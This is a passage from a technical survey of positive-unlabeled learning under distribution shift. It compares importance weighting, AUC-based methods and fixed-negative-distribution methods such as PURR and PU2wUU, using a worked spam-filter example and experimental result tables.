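Sakai and Shimizu tested their method on small kernel models rather than neural networks, and estimated both π_S and the weights from data. In their experiment with even and odd digits, they used 100 labelled positives and 500 unlabelled images from each population. When the mix of even digits changed, the correct weight was 9 for 0s and 2s and 1/9 for the other even digits, so about ten of the labelled images should have carried nine-tenths of the total weight. The PUc risk gave an error of 31.7 per cent, only slightly below the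 33.7 per cent without weights.

When the mix of odd digits changed instead, PUc had an error of 30.7 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for the unweighted formula with target unlabelled data. Both formulas are valid in this case, so the gap of about 11 points probably comes from estimating and using weights that the task did not require.

They also split seven standard datasets at the median distance from the average example, drawing the source mostly from the inner half and the target mostly from the outer half. With 300 labelled positives, weighting lowered the error by 1.7 to 4.4 points on six datasets and made no difference on the seventh. The error fell most, from 20.3 to 15.9 per cent, in telling newsgroup posts about computing from posts in discussion groups. Supervised training with weights and 300 labelled negatives reached 4.9 per cent on the same task, so the lack of labelled negatives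 raised the error far more than the shift did. Hammoudeh and Lowd later used PUc as their main baseline.

### Ranking instead of classifying

When positives are rare, a classifier that flags nothing has a low error, so a ranking is often more useful. *Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) extends importance weighting to the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives.

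Under covariate shift, both target classes are weighted versions of the source classes:

p_T(x) = w(x)·p_S(x)·π_S/π_T and n_T(x) = w(x)·n_S(x)·(1 − π_S)/(1 − π_T).

As in ranking with confidence scores, a symmetric loss lets the learner compare positives with the whole population instead of with negatives. Let f(x, x′) be the loss for a positive x compared with another input x′. One objective is the average of w(x)·w(x′)·f(x, x′), with x from the source positives and x′ from the source unlabelled data. A second takes x′ from the target unlabelled data and drops w(x′). The method minimises a weighted average of the two, with the weights chosen on validation data. The class priors only rescale the loss or add a constant, so the method doesn't require them.

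Errors in the weights carry over to the classifier, and weights are hard to estimate for images. The method therefore alternates between updating the weights and updating the classifier, using the same neural network layers to extract features for both. On SVHN, this gave an AUC of 0.690, compared with 0.608 for estimating the weights first. On the other three image datasets, the AUC differed by at most about 0.01.

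The experiments used 50 labelled positives and 3,000 unlabelled images from each population. In MNIST and SVHN, where odd digits were the positives, digits 0 to 3 made up 90 per cent of the source and 10 per cent of the target. The other two datasets had similar shifts, so the mix changed within both classes. The table shows AUCs averaged over positive shares of 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
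|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with weights | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.886 |
| AUC without weights, source unlabelled data | 0.787 | 0.908 | 0.547 | 0.874 |
| AUC without weights, target unlabelled data | 0.799 | 0.874 | 0.700 | 0.877 |
| PUc with a neural network | 0.716 | 0.881 | 0.504 | 0.528 |
| AUC assuming fixed negatives | 0.460 | 0.694 | 0.249 | 0.466 |

On each dataset, the weighted method either beat the better of the two unweighted methods by less than a point or lost to it. It was more reliable, though, since each unweighted method did clearly worse on at least one dataset, and a mixture of the two without weights scored only 0.877 on Fashion-MNIST. PUc did badly mainly because it optimizes for accuracy when positives are rare.

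Kumagai and colleagues created the shift themselves in most of their tests. One exception used hospital records to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted within 30 days, with source and target patients admitted by different routes. Weighting did not improve the ranking on this more natural shift. The weighted method had an AUC of 0.694, compared with 0.700 for unweighted training on source data alone.

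The last row of the table comes from a method that the same group proposed in *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift* (2024). It assumes that the distribution of negatives stays fixed, which was false here. Scores below 0.5 mean that it ranked negatives above positives more often than not. Kumagai and colleagues attribute these scores to the false assumption and the small number of target positives. The false assumption alone would not explain them, because the method in effect ranks inputs by u_T/n_S and no input in these datasets belongs to both classes. With unlimited data, it would therefore still rank every positive above every negative.

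### When an input changes its meaning

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) lists spam filtering among the applications of covariate shift. In the original mailbox, however, spammers switched to fake invoices, which raised the posterior probability that an invoice is spam from 0 to 0.9.

The source covers every kind of target email, so the learner can compute all the weights. They are 0 for lottery offers, 8.3 for invoices, 0.91 for newsletters and 0.83 for personal mail. Weighting lottery offers at 0 discards nine-tenths of the labelled spam and leaves only the newsletters. Weighting invoices at 8.3 raises their share from 6 per cent, as in last year's mail, to half, as in this year's. The invoices were all genuine last year and remain so after weighting, because weights change how much an input counts but not which class it belongs to.

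Assuming covariate shift again leads to a filter that flags nothing. Its error is 50 per cent, but the PUc risk estimates it at 3.6 per cent. Using the relative ratio with α = 0.5 lowers the weight on invoices to 1.8, but they still count as legitimate.

### Why covariate shift and fixed negatives rarely go together

The formula for n_T shows exactly when both assumptions can hold. If n_T = n_S, then

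w(x) = (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S)

wherever negatives occur, which is the uniform rescaling mentioned earlier.

The first example in this section fails this test, because the weights on its three kinds of legitimate mail range from 0.56 to 3.33. The distribution of negatives across the four kinds of email changes from (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to about (0, 0.25, 0.51, 0.25), even though each kind is as likely to be spam as before.

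Assuming fixed negatives in that example would be as bad as assuming covariate shift in the original mailbox. Suppose the learner knows that 19 per cent of this year's mail is spam. It would estimate legitimate mail as 0.81·(0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and subtracting that from u_T would leave (0.10, 0.12, 0.26, −0.29) for spam. The filter would flag invoices and newsletters as well as lottery offers, because more than half of each would appear to be spam. Its error would be 61 per cent, when 9.1 per cent is attainable. The learner could tell that something was wrong from the negative entry for personal mail, since a share of mail cannot be negative.

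Both assumptions hold if, for example, lottery offers fall from 36 to 20 per cent of mail and everything else becomes 1.25 times as common. Legitimate mail then keeps its old mix, and 18 per cent of newsletters are still spam. But this requires spam newsletters and legitimate newsletters to grow by exactly the same factor, and there is usually no reason to expect that where the classes overlap.

### Which changes fit which assumption

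Covariate shift is plausible when the change affects who or what enters the population and the recorded features capture that change. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in age or background, while the same symptoms indicate the same disease. If the target hospital has older patients, its healthy patients are older too, so the distribution of negatives also changes. If the patients also differ in something the records omit, such as exposure to a toxin, the same symptoms may carry a different risk, in which case covariate shift does not hold either.

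Kumagai and colleagues also mention different measuring instruments as a possible source of covariate shift. This example is less convincing, because if one hospital's device reads systematically higher, the same reading corresponds to a different true value there, and the posterior at that reading changes.

Fixed negatives are plausible when something new produces positives without changing the rest of the population. Kumagai and colleagues (2024) give the examples of a new pathogen, which changes the sick but not the healthy, and factory inspection, where defects vary widely but normal products stay much the same. If a new pathogen causes fever, a feverish patient is more likely to be ill than before, which covariate shift does not allow.

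Both papers use computer security as an example. The 2025 paper says that attackers keep inventing new attacks and treats the result as covariate shift. The 2024 paper describes attackers who change their methods to get past detectors while normal traffic changes little, and treats that as a shift in the positives alone. The two descriptions are compatible, but the assumptions give different answers when a new attack imitates normal traffic. The imitation raises the posterior probability that some familiar-looking traffic is an attack, which only the assumption of fixed negatives allows. Covariate shift fits better when attackers use the same attacks in different proportions and the mix of normal traffic also changes, for example because a company has moved its staff to new software. A few labelled positives from the target can remove the need to choose between the assumptions, as in *Importance-Weighted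 Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*.

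## Why a fixed negative distribution makes recovery possible

In the original mailbox, where spammers switched from lottery offers to fake invoices, assuming covariate shift led to a filter that flags nothing and misses all the spam. Assuming instead that legitimate mail has stayed the same leads to the best possible filter, from the same data. Hammoudeh and Lowd rely on four premises:

- The labelled positives are a fair sample of the source positives, so they reveal p_S.
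- The learner has unlabelled data from both populations, which reveal u_S and u_T.
- The learner knows both class priors, π_S and π_T.
- Negatives have the same distribution n in both populations.

### Two subtractions

The learner starts with ordinary PU learning on last year's mail. Taking the spam out of the source pool leaves the legitimate mail:

n(x) = (u_S(x) − π_S·p_S(x)) / (1 − π_S).

A fraction 1 − π_T of this year's mail is legitimate and follows the same n. Taking that out of the target pool leaves this year's spam:

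π_T·p_T(x) = u_T(x) − (1 − π_T)·n(x).

| Kind of email | Source mail u_S | Source spam 0.4·p_S | Legitimate mail n | Target mail u_T | Target legitimate mail 0.5·n | Target spam 0.5·p_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake invoices and real bills | 0.06 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Newsletters | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Personal mail | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

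The last column is exactly right, although nobody ever labelled a fake invoice as spam and last year's mail contained none.

The best classifier flags an input when spam outweighs legitimate mail there, so when π_T·p_T(x) is greater than (1 − π_T)·n(x). The two add up to u_T(x), so the rule becomes

u_T(x) > 2(1 − π_T)·n(x).

The filter flags a kind of email if it is more than twice as common as legitimate mail alone would make it, that is, if u_T(x) > 2(1 − π_T)·n(x). With π_T = 0.5 the factor 2(1 − π_T) is 1, so the learner compares u_T with n. The filter flags invoices (0.5 against 0.1) and lets through newsletters (0.2 against 0.3) and personal mail (0.3 against 0.6). This is the best possible filter, with an error of 10 per cent. The learner can calculate this error itself because it now has the full posterior, 1 − (1 − π_T)·n(x)/u_T(x).

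Hammoudeh and Lowd do both subtractions on average losses, as in the ordinary PU risk, instead of on densities, so the argument doesn't depend on such a table.

### What the labelled positives are for

Putting the two steps together gives a rule in terms of the observed distributions:

u_T(x) > [2(1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S)]·(u_S(x) − π_S·p_S(x)).

The labelled positives enter only through p_S, and all the learner does with p_S is subtract it from the source pool. It never compares this year's mail with last year's spam. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain the idea by imagining a perfect classifier for the source. It would remove every positive from the source pool and leave a fair sample of the target's negatives, whatever those positives looked like.

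For instance, if last year's spam had consisted entirely of imitation personal mail, the source pool would have been (0, 0.06, 0.18, 0.76). Subtracting 0.4 from the last entry and dividing by 0.6 gives (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). This is the same distribution of legitimate mail as before, so it leads to the same filter for this year. If there had been no spam last year, the source pool would already be a sample of legitimate mail and the learner would need no labels.

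This is why source and target positives need not share any inputs. Importance weighting reweights source positives to represent target positives, so it fails for any kind of positive absent from the source. A fixed negative distribution instead lets a learner recover the target positives from the target pool, which already contains them.

### Removing one premise at a time

The subtraction assumes that the reported spam is representative of all source spam. Source spam that users never report stays in the pool and counts as legitimate mail, so the filter underestimates how likely that kind of mail is to be spam. How much this matters depends on the margin. When users reported lottery offers but no spam newsletters, the estimate of n for newsletters was 0.37 instead of 0.3. With that value the filter still flags invoices and passes newsletters, but it estimates that spam newsletters make up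 1.7 per cent of this year's mail, when the true figure is 5 per cent. This year's fake invoices would get through only if unreported fake invoices had made up at least 60 per cent of last year's spam. If the labels are biased, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest finding the source negatives with a method designed for such labels.

**Source unlabelled data.** Without last year's unlabelled mail, n cannot be recovered, so assuming that it is fixed does not help, as shown earlier. A fair sample of legitimate mail could replace all the source data, including the labelled spam and π_S, but such a sample is usually unavailable in PU learning.

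*Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) notes that the negative distribution is uniquely determined if the class prior is known, and that further assumptions are needed if it isn't. The two priors have different roles, and errors in them have different effects. If the learner guessed 0.2 for π_S instead of the true value of 0.4, it would subtract only half of last year's spam. Lottery offers would then appear to make up 22.5 per cent of legitimate mail, and if a few came back this year, the filter would let them through.

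A wrong guess for π_T does not affect n or the ranking of inputs, which the learner can get from u_T(x)/n(x). This ratio is 5 for invoices, 0.67 for newsletters and 0.5 for personal mail. The guess affects only the cut-off for the ratio, 2(1 − π_T). In the mailbox example, any guess below two-thirds gives the best decisions. A guess of 0.7 lowers the cut-off to 0.6, so the filter also flags newsletters and its error doubles to 20 per cent.

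**Fixed negatives.** If legitimate mail has changed from n_S to n_T, the second subtraction gives

π_T·p_T(x) + (1 − π_T)·(n_T(x) − n_S(x)).

The learner therefore mistakes any growth in a kind of legitimate mail for spam. Sometimes a negative entry exposes the mistake, as it did for personal mail in the covariate shift example, but if every entry is zero or more, the learner cannot detect it. More of this year's mail would not help, because it would only make the estimate of u_T more precise, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

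**Target unlabelled data.** Without this year's unlabelled mail, a learner would still have information about legitimate mail but none about the new spam. It could only flag mail that would be unusual among legitimate mail, which would work only if the new spam were unusual in that way.

### Finding a new class next to a known one

Once the learner knows n, it no longer needs the labelled positives. Its remaining task is to find a new class in an unlabelled pool that also contains a known class. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied this problem on its own in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. In their terms, legitimate mail is the "nominal" class and this year's spam is the novelty.

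Dividing the mixture equation for the target by n(x) gives

u_T(x)/n(x) = (1 − π_T) + π_T·p_T(x)/n(x).

As long as π_T is above zero, u_T(x)/n(x) rises exactly when p_T(x)/n(x) does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest p_T/n catches the largest possible share of novelties for a given rate of false alarms, so flagging those with the highest u_T/n does too. One can therefore train a classifier to tell known negatives from unlabelled data, as if the unlabelled data were all novelties, and set the threshold by its false-alarm rate on the known negatives. This doesn't require knowing π_T. An owner prepared to lose 10 per cent of legitimate mail would get a filter that flags all invoices and catches 90 per cent of the spam.

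Blanchard and colleagues prove that this also holds when the learner must choose from a limited family of classifiers, under a mild condition on the family. They also bound the damage when training is imperfect. If a classifier exceeds the false-alarm limit by at most ε, and lets through a share L more of the unlabelled pool than the best classifier would, then its excess rate of missed novelties is at most

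(L + (1 − π_T)·ε)/π_T.

If L and ε are both one percentage point and half the mail is spam, the bound is 3 percentage points. If only 1 per cent of the mail were spam, the bound would be 199 points, which guarantees nothing.

These results carry over to the spam filter, except that Blanchard and colleagues assume a real sample of the known class, while the filter has only an estimate of n from the source data. The two rankings are exactly equivalent when n is exact, but their finite-sample guarantees don't account for errors in estimating n.

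Without a target pool, the usual approach is to flag inputs where the known class is rare. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if the novelties are spread evenly over the range of the known class. It would work in the mailbox example, because invoices are rare among legitimate mail. But if this year's spammers had imitated personal mail, the most common legitimate kind, this approach would flag personal mail last. The target pool would show that personal mail had risen to 80 per cent of all mail, even though legitimate mail accounts for only 30 per cent.

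#### Several known classes

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) extends the problem to several known classes. Each known class keeps its distribution, but the class shares may change and a new class may appear in the target. The paper's example is a system trained to diagnose several diseases when a new one, such as COVID-19, appears. If the target shares are known, subtracting the known classes' weighted distributions from the target distribution again recovers the new class's distribution, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior. With one known class, the problem reduces to PU learning, where the known class is the labelled one.

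Most of their theory concerns whether the shares are identifiable. With one known class, they are identifiable if that class produces some inputs that the new class never does. Personal mail meets this condition in the mailbox, since none of it is spam this year. Identifying the shares is harder with several known classes. Garg and colleagues construct a case with two known classes and five possible inputs in which the same data fit a new class that makes up either 40 or 31 per cent of the target. Both solutions include inputs that the new class never produces, but these inputs differ between the two solutions. With several known classes, the shares are identifiable if each known class has inputs that no other class produces, or if the new class never overlaps with the known ones and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent.

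In the mailbox, we cannot relax the assumption of fixed negatives by treating bills, newsletters and personal mail as three known classes and letting their proportions change. No kind of email appears only among real bills, so a rise in invoices could mean more bills or more fakes, even to someone who knew π_T. Fixing the whole distribution of legitimate mail removes this ambiguity because it fixes the share of bills in that mail.

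The approach works on images where the classes are easier to separate. Garg and colleagues hid some classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and changed the proportions of the rest. Their method, PULSE, reweights the known classes to match their proportions in the target, then merges them and solves a single PU problem. They compared it with solving a separate PU problem for each known class, and with a classifier that ignores the new class.

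| Accuracy on the target, per cent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the new class | 67.1 | 46.6 |
| A separate PU problem for each known class | 83.6 | 36.3 |
| PULSE | 86.1 | 63.4 |

Solving a separate problem for each known class did badly on CIFAR-100 because each solution tends to overestimate the share of its class, and the errors add up. The estimated share of the new class was off by 30 percentage points, compared with 8 for PULSE.

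These experiments kept the distribution of each known class fixed by design. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions that make the answer identifiable under label shift are not sufficient when those distributions also change.

### Is it the negatives that stay the same?

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that the negative distribution is usually fixed in adversarial settings, because attackers adapt quickly while ordinary mail and software change much more slowly. The natural terrain in their land-cover example is stable too. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) mentions a face recognition system that knows a company's authorised staff and has to deal with visitors and intruders. The known class in that example is a list of people that the company controls.

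But in many tasks the negative class is everything that isn't positive. Li, Liu and Ng (2010), in *Negative Training Data can be Harmful to Text Classification*, make the opposite assumption, that the positives stay the same and the negatives change. One of their examples is also spam. They argue that unsolicited advertisements look much alike at a university and at a company, but the rest of the mail can be quite different. Another is finding blogs about the stock market on a large hosting site, where the negatives cover an arbitrary range of topics. They recommend discarding any labelled negatives and using the labelled positives with unlabelled target data, which is the harmless case where only the negatives shift.

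*Social Media Text Classification under Negative Covariate Shift* (Fei and Liu, 2015) gives a similar reason for expecting the negatives to change. A researcher who wants posts about a political issue knows what they look like and can label plenty of them, but the irrelevant posts cover a huge and constantly changing set of other topics. If none of the labelled negatives are about sport and sports posts turn up later, the classifier may put them in either class.

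The two accounts of spam describe different shifts, so they don't contradict each other. From one year to the next in one person's mailbox, spammers have a motive to change what they send, and the person's friends and employer mostly don't. Two organisations may receive the same spam campaigns in the same year, while their legitimate mail reflects what each organisation does. Which class is fixed therefore depends both on the subject matter and on whether the source and target differ in time, place or something else.

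The objection is most serious when the negative class gains new members. If no legitimate email of a certain kind arrived last year, n(x) is zero for that kind, and the rule flags every such email this year. Suppose the owner's child starts school, and notices from the school make up 10 per cent of this year's mail. The filter would flag all of them. Importance weighting with target unlabelled data makes the opposite mistake by treating every input that is new in the target as negative. Neither method can learn from the data whether a new kind of email is spam, because each assumes the answer. A fixed negative distribution is therefore easiest to defend where something limits what can count as negative, such as a staff list, a single landscape or the normal output of one production line.

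## Training methods that use a fixed negative distribution, and their results

Both subtractions can be done by hand when there are only four kinds of email and their distributions are known. With photographs or real text, the learner has only samples, so it must subtract average losses while it trains a classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed three methods for doing this in 2020. Two of them, PU2wUU and PU2aPNU, first turn the source pool into a set of negatives and then train the final classifier on it. The third, PURR, combines these two steps in one formula.

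R⁺(q) is the average loss over a distribution q when the correct label is taken to be positive for every example, and R⁻(q) is the average loss when it is taken to be negative. Under the zero-one loss, R⁺(u_T) is the share of this year's mail that a filter lets through, and R⁻(u_T) is the share it flags.

### Turning the source pool into negatives

The two-step methods first train a classifier by ordinary PU learning on the labelled positives and the source unlabelled data. Its output σ̂(x) estimates the probability that an example with features x is negative. Any PU method that produces probabilities would work. Hammoudeh and Lowd use their absolute-value risk with the logistic loss, which is lowest when the outputs match the true probabilities.

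Each source unlabelled example then gets the weight σ̂(x)/(1 − π_S). If σ̂ is exact, Bayes' rule gives

u_S(x)·σ̂(x)/(1 − π_S) = n(x),

so averages over the weighted pool are averages over negatives. In the mailbox, the probabilities of being legitimate are 0 for lottery offers, 1 for invoices, 0.82 for newsletters and 1 for personal mail. Multiplying last year's mail by these and dividing by 0.6 again gives the correct distribution of legitimate mail, (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The learner never has to decide which newsletters were spam, because each one counts as 0.82 of a legitimate email.

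The second step is PU learning with the classes swapped. The learner now has a stand-in for a sample of negatives, written ñ below, and a pool of target examples that may belong to either class. Subtracting the negatives from the pool leaves the loss on target positives:

π_T·R⁺(p_T) = R⁺(u_T) − (1 − π_T)·R⁺(n).

PU2wUU trains the final classifier to minimise

|R⁺(u_T) − (1 − π_T)·R⁺(ñ)| + (1 − π_T)·R⁻(ñ).

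A filter that flags only invoices lets through half of this year's mail and 90 per cent of legitimate mail. The first part of the formula, the missed spam, is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05. The second part, the false alarms, is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The total is 10 per cent, which is the filter's true error. Labelled positives do not appear in the formula and affect the result only through σ̂.

### Reusing the labelled positives

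If some of the old spam still circulates, ignoring the labels in the second step wastes information. PU2aPNU puts them back, with a parameter ρ between 0 and 1 that sets how much they count:

(1 − ρ)·π_T·R⁺(p_S) + ρ·|R⁺(u_T) − (1 − π_T)·R⁺(ñ)| + (1 − π_T)·R⁻(ñ).

When ñ is exact, this is the risk on an imaginary population with the target's negatives and class prior, in which a fraction ρ of the positives come from the target and the rest from the source. The method is the same as PU2wUU at ρ = 1 and ignores the target unlabelled data at ρ = 0.

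In the original mailbox, any ρ from about 0.12 upwards leads to a filter that flags both invoices and lottery offers. Flagging lottery offers does no harm, because no legitimate mail looks like them. Old positives do harm only when they resemble negatives. Suppose last year's spam had consisted entirely of imitation personal mail, and this year's mail were unchanged. At ρ = 0.5, the old spam contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the loss from letting personal mail through, while flagging personal mail adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in false alarms, so the filter lets it through. At ρ = 0.3, the old spam contributes 0.35, which is more than 0.3, so the filter flags all personal mail and its error rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

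Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend a ρ near 1 when the user expects the positives to have changed a lot and near 0 when the user expects little change. They used 0.5 in their experiments because they assumed the user knows nothing about the shift.

### One nested formula

Sakai and Shimizu had left open whether a single joint method could handle this kind of shift. PURR, short for "positive-unlabeled recursive risk", is such a method. It starts from the target risk, π_T·R⁺(p_T) + (1 − π_T)·R⁻(n), and replaces each quantity that the learner cannot measure with a difference of quantities that it can. The two average losses on negatives come from the source:

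N⁺ = |R⁺(u_S) − π_S·R⁺(p_S)| / (1 − π_S)

N⁻ = |R⁻(u_S) − π_S·R⁻(p_S)| / (1 − π_S)

The loss on target positives is the loss on the target pool minus the share due to negatives, which uses N⁺. The whole estimate is

|R⁺(u_T) − (1 − π_T)·N⁺| + (1 − π_T)·N⁻.

For the filter that flags only invoices, R⁺(u_S) is 0.94, and R⁺(p_S) is 1 because last year's spam contained no invoices. N⁺ is therefore (0.94 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.9, and the first part of the estimate is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. N⁻ is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, so the second part is also 0.05. The total is again 10 per cent, and this calculation does not need a first classifier.

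PURR is a joint method, so it has no intermediate result to get wrong, but it is harder to optimise than the two-step methods. It contains three differences that can go wrong through chance or memorisation, one of them nested inside another, whereas the final step of each two-step method contains only one.

This can mislead training, as the mailbox example shows. Suppose a network flags only invoices in both unlabelled pools, but has also memorised 15 per cent of the labelled spam and flags it. R⁺(p_S) falls from 1 to 0.85, which raises N⁺ from 0.9 to 1. R⁻(p_S) rises from 0 to 0.15, which lowers N⁻ from 0.1 to 0. Both parts of the estimate fall from 0.05 to 0, so the estimated error is zero although the true error is still 10 per cent. Taking absolute values does not prevent this, because none of the differences is negative yet. The estimate would rise again only after further memorisation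 made two of them negative. In PU2wUU, memorising labelled spam cannot lower the final classifier's estimated error, because the formula for that classifier does not include labelled spam, but the first classifier can still memorise it.

Using a floor at zero instead of absolute values would complicate PURR further, because the training algorithm would have to check the three differences in a fixed order for each mini-batch and choose among four possible steps.

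### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems are about consistency. An estimate is consistent if, with enough data, it is almost certain to be within any chosen distance of the true value.

For the two-step methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that if σ̂ equals the true probability everywhere, the weighted source pool gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on negatives. If σ̂ is learned, the estimate is consistent if some algorithm can learn the true probability function, so that the average absolute error of σ̂ shrinks to zero as the source data grow. The theorem also requires a bounded loss and π_S below 1. A consistent estimate for negatives makes the full PU2wUU risk estimate consistent too.

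PURR needs no first classifier, so its theorem makes no assumption about one. The theorem does require a bounded loss, and the average losses obtained by subtraction must be above zero. Under these conditions the estimate is consistent but usually biased, because the absolute values change it whenever chance makes a difference negative. The two outer absolute values can only raise the estimate, but the inner one can also lower it, because the formula subtracts N⁺. The proof in Hammoudeh and Lowd's supplement wrongly treats every change as upward. This error does not affect consistency, because all these changes become rarer as the samples grow.

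As with nnPU's bias bound, both theorems apply to a classifier chosen in advance, not to one found by training. The condition on σ̂ is also hard to meet because it concerns probabilities, not just decisions. A first classifier could label every source email as well as possible and still give newsletters a probability of 1 instead of 0.82.

### How first-step errors carry over

An error in σ̂ matters only if it changes a decision in the second step. With π_T = 0.5, the final filter flags a kind of email when its share of target mail exceeds its estimated share of legitimate mail. It flags newsletters if σ̂ for them falls below 0.55 (the true value is 0.82), and personal mail if σ̂ falls below 0.5 (the true value is 1). The decision on invoices doesn't depend on σ̂, because they were only 6 per cent of last year's mail and are half of this year's.

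The margin for error shrinks when the source contains more positives, because the learner divides by 1 − π_S. If 90 per cent of last year's mail had been spam, the correct σ̂ for newsletters would be 0.25, and any value below 0.17 would make the filter flag them. An error of 0.08 would then have the same effect as an error of 0.27 in the original example.

Experiments show the same pattern. In one task, the labelled positives were the digits 7 and 9, the target positives were all odd digits, and the negatives were even digits. As π_S rose from 0.29 to 0.5 to 0.71, PU2wUU's error rose from 6.0 to 8.3 to 14.8 per cent. The error of the other two methods also rose with each increase in π_S.

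Neural networks often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Hammoudeh and Lowd tried two cruder versions of the first step. "Hard" weighting rounds each σ̂(x) to 0 or 1. "Top-k" weighting uses the known class prior, π_S, and treats that fraction of the pool, the examples that look most positive, as positive and the rest as negative. Neither version is consistent when the classes overlap, but top-k weighting often worked better than the probabilities. It cut PU2wUU's error from 8.0 to 6.4 per cent in the task with 7s and 9s, in a separate set of runs. On the tabular dataset epsilon, however, both versions had errors above 50 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the original weights. Top-k weighting also depends heavily on an accurate π_S.

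The final classifier can be accurate even when the first step does poorly. In the photograph task with labelled cats and dogs but unseen planes and cars, the first classifier had trouble telling the cats and dogs from the negatives (deer and horses). After rounding, it mislabelled 21 per cent of the source pool. PU2wUU, which used the unrounded probabilities, had a final error of only 11.2 per cent. Cats and dogs left among the supposed negatives do little harm here, because they do not appear in the target and look nothing like planes.

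### Positives that nobody had labelled

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. For the two image sets, Hammoudeh and Lowd drew 1,000 labelled positives and 5,000 unlabelled examples from each population. For the newsgroups they used half as many of each. They ran every experiment 100 times and gave the true class priors to every method that needs them.

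Each dataset had a version with no shift, one in which some target positives had no labelled counterpart, and one in which no target positives did. In the partly unseen versions, the labelled positives included only 7s and 9s among the odd digits, only planes among the vehicles, or only posts about recreation and items for sale among a wider range of topics. The wholly unseen version of MNIST used 1s and 3s as labelled positives, 5s and 7s as target positives, and 0s and 2s as negatives.

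The table gives the percentage of test examples misclassified. "Weighting" is Sakai and Shimizu's PUc method, "ordinary PU" is nnPU, and "target labels" is a reference classifier trained on labelled target data.

| Task | PURR | PU2aPNU | PU2wUU | Weighting | Ordinary PU | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no shift | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, partly unseen | 9.4 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 2.8 |
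| MNIST, wholly unseen | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 1.1 |
| Newsgroups, no shift | 15.4 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Newsgroups, partly unseen | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 10.5 |
| Newsgroups, wholly unseen | 5.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, no shift | 14.1 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, partly unseen | 13.8 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 27.4 | 9.8 |
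| CIFAR-10, wholly unseen | 14.1 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 33.1 | 47.5 | 7.7 |

In every task with a shift, all three new methods beat both weighting and ordinary PU learning by a wide margin. On MNIST and the newsgroups, the tasks with wholly unseen positives have lower errors because they involve fewer kinds of example and are easier, as the last column shows, not because unseen positives are easier to find.

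On MNIST, the new methods did better with unrepresentative labels than with representative ones. PU2aPNU's error was 7.1 per cent when the labels covered only 7s and 9s, and 10.0 per cent when they covered all odd digits. This is probably because the labels are used mainly to remove positives from the source pool, and 7s and 9s are easier to remove than the full set of odd digits. The first classifier's average labelling error was about 11 per cent in the 7s-and-9s task and 16 per cent when the source contained all the odd digits.

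The two-step methods' results differed much as their formulas predict. PU2aPNU beat PU2wUU in all the partly unseen tasks, where some labelled positives resembled target positives, but lost to it in all three wholly unseen tasks.

#### When the labels are already fair

When the positives had not shifted, ordinary PU learning performed best on all three datasets. Its advantage was largest on MNIST, where its error was 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.0 to 11.6 per cent for the new methods. Ordinary PU learning can use the labelled positives directly as examples of the target positives, whereas the new methods recover the target positives through subtractions, each of which adds noise. Using one of the new methods as a precaution may therefore nearly double the error if the positives have not changed.

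Ordinary PU learning can also do better when the bias is mild. Hammoudeh and Lowd followed Kato et al.'s procedure and labelled only the positives that a fully trained network rated as most certain. With 3,000 unlabelled images from each population, nnPU had an error of 8.8 per cent on MNIST, compared with 9.7 for PU2aPNU and 15.9 for Kato et al.'s own method. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, nnPU again had a lower error than PU2aPNU, at 24.6 per cent against 29.7. On Fashion-MNIST, PU2aPNU did better, with an error of 5.3 per cent against 8.5 for nnPU.

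In another experiment, the positives were 8s and 9s, and the share of 8s among the source positives rose in steps from half to 100%. PURR's error stayed about the same, the two-step methods improved, and weighting and ordinary PU learning got worse.

#### How fair the comparison was

These tests kept the negatives fixed and changed only the positives, as the new methods assume. They also violated an assumption of the main baseline, importance weighting, because the source did not cover every kind of target positive. The large gaps therefore show the effect of wrongly assuming covariate shift, and are not evidence that weighting is worse where it applies.

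Weighting also used a kernel model, while the other methods used neural networks. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since weighting did at least as well as the new methods when there was no shift. Hammoudeh and Lowd used small networks with at most three fully connected layers, and for photographs and text they used features from pretrained networks.

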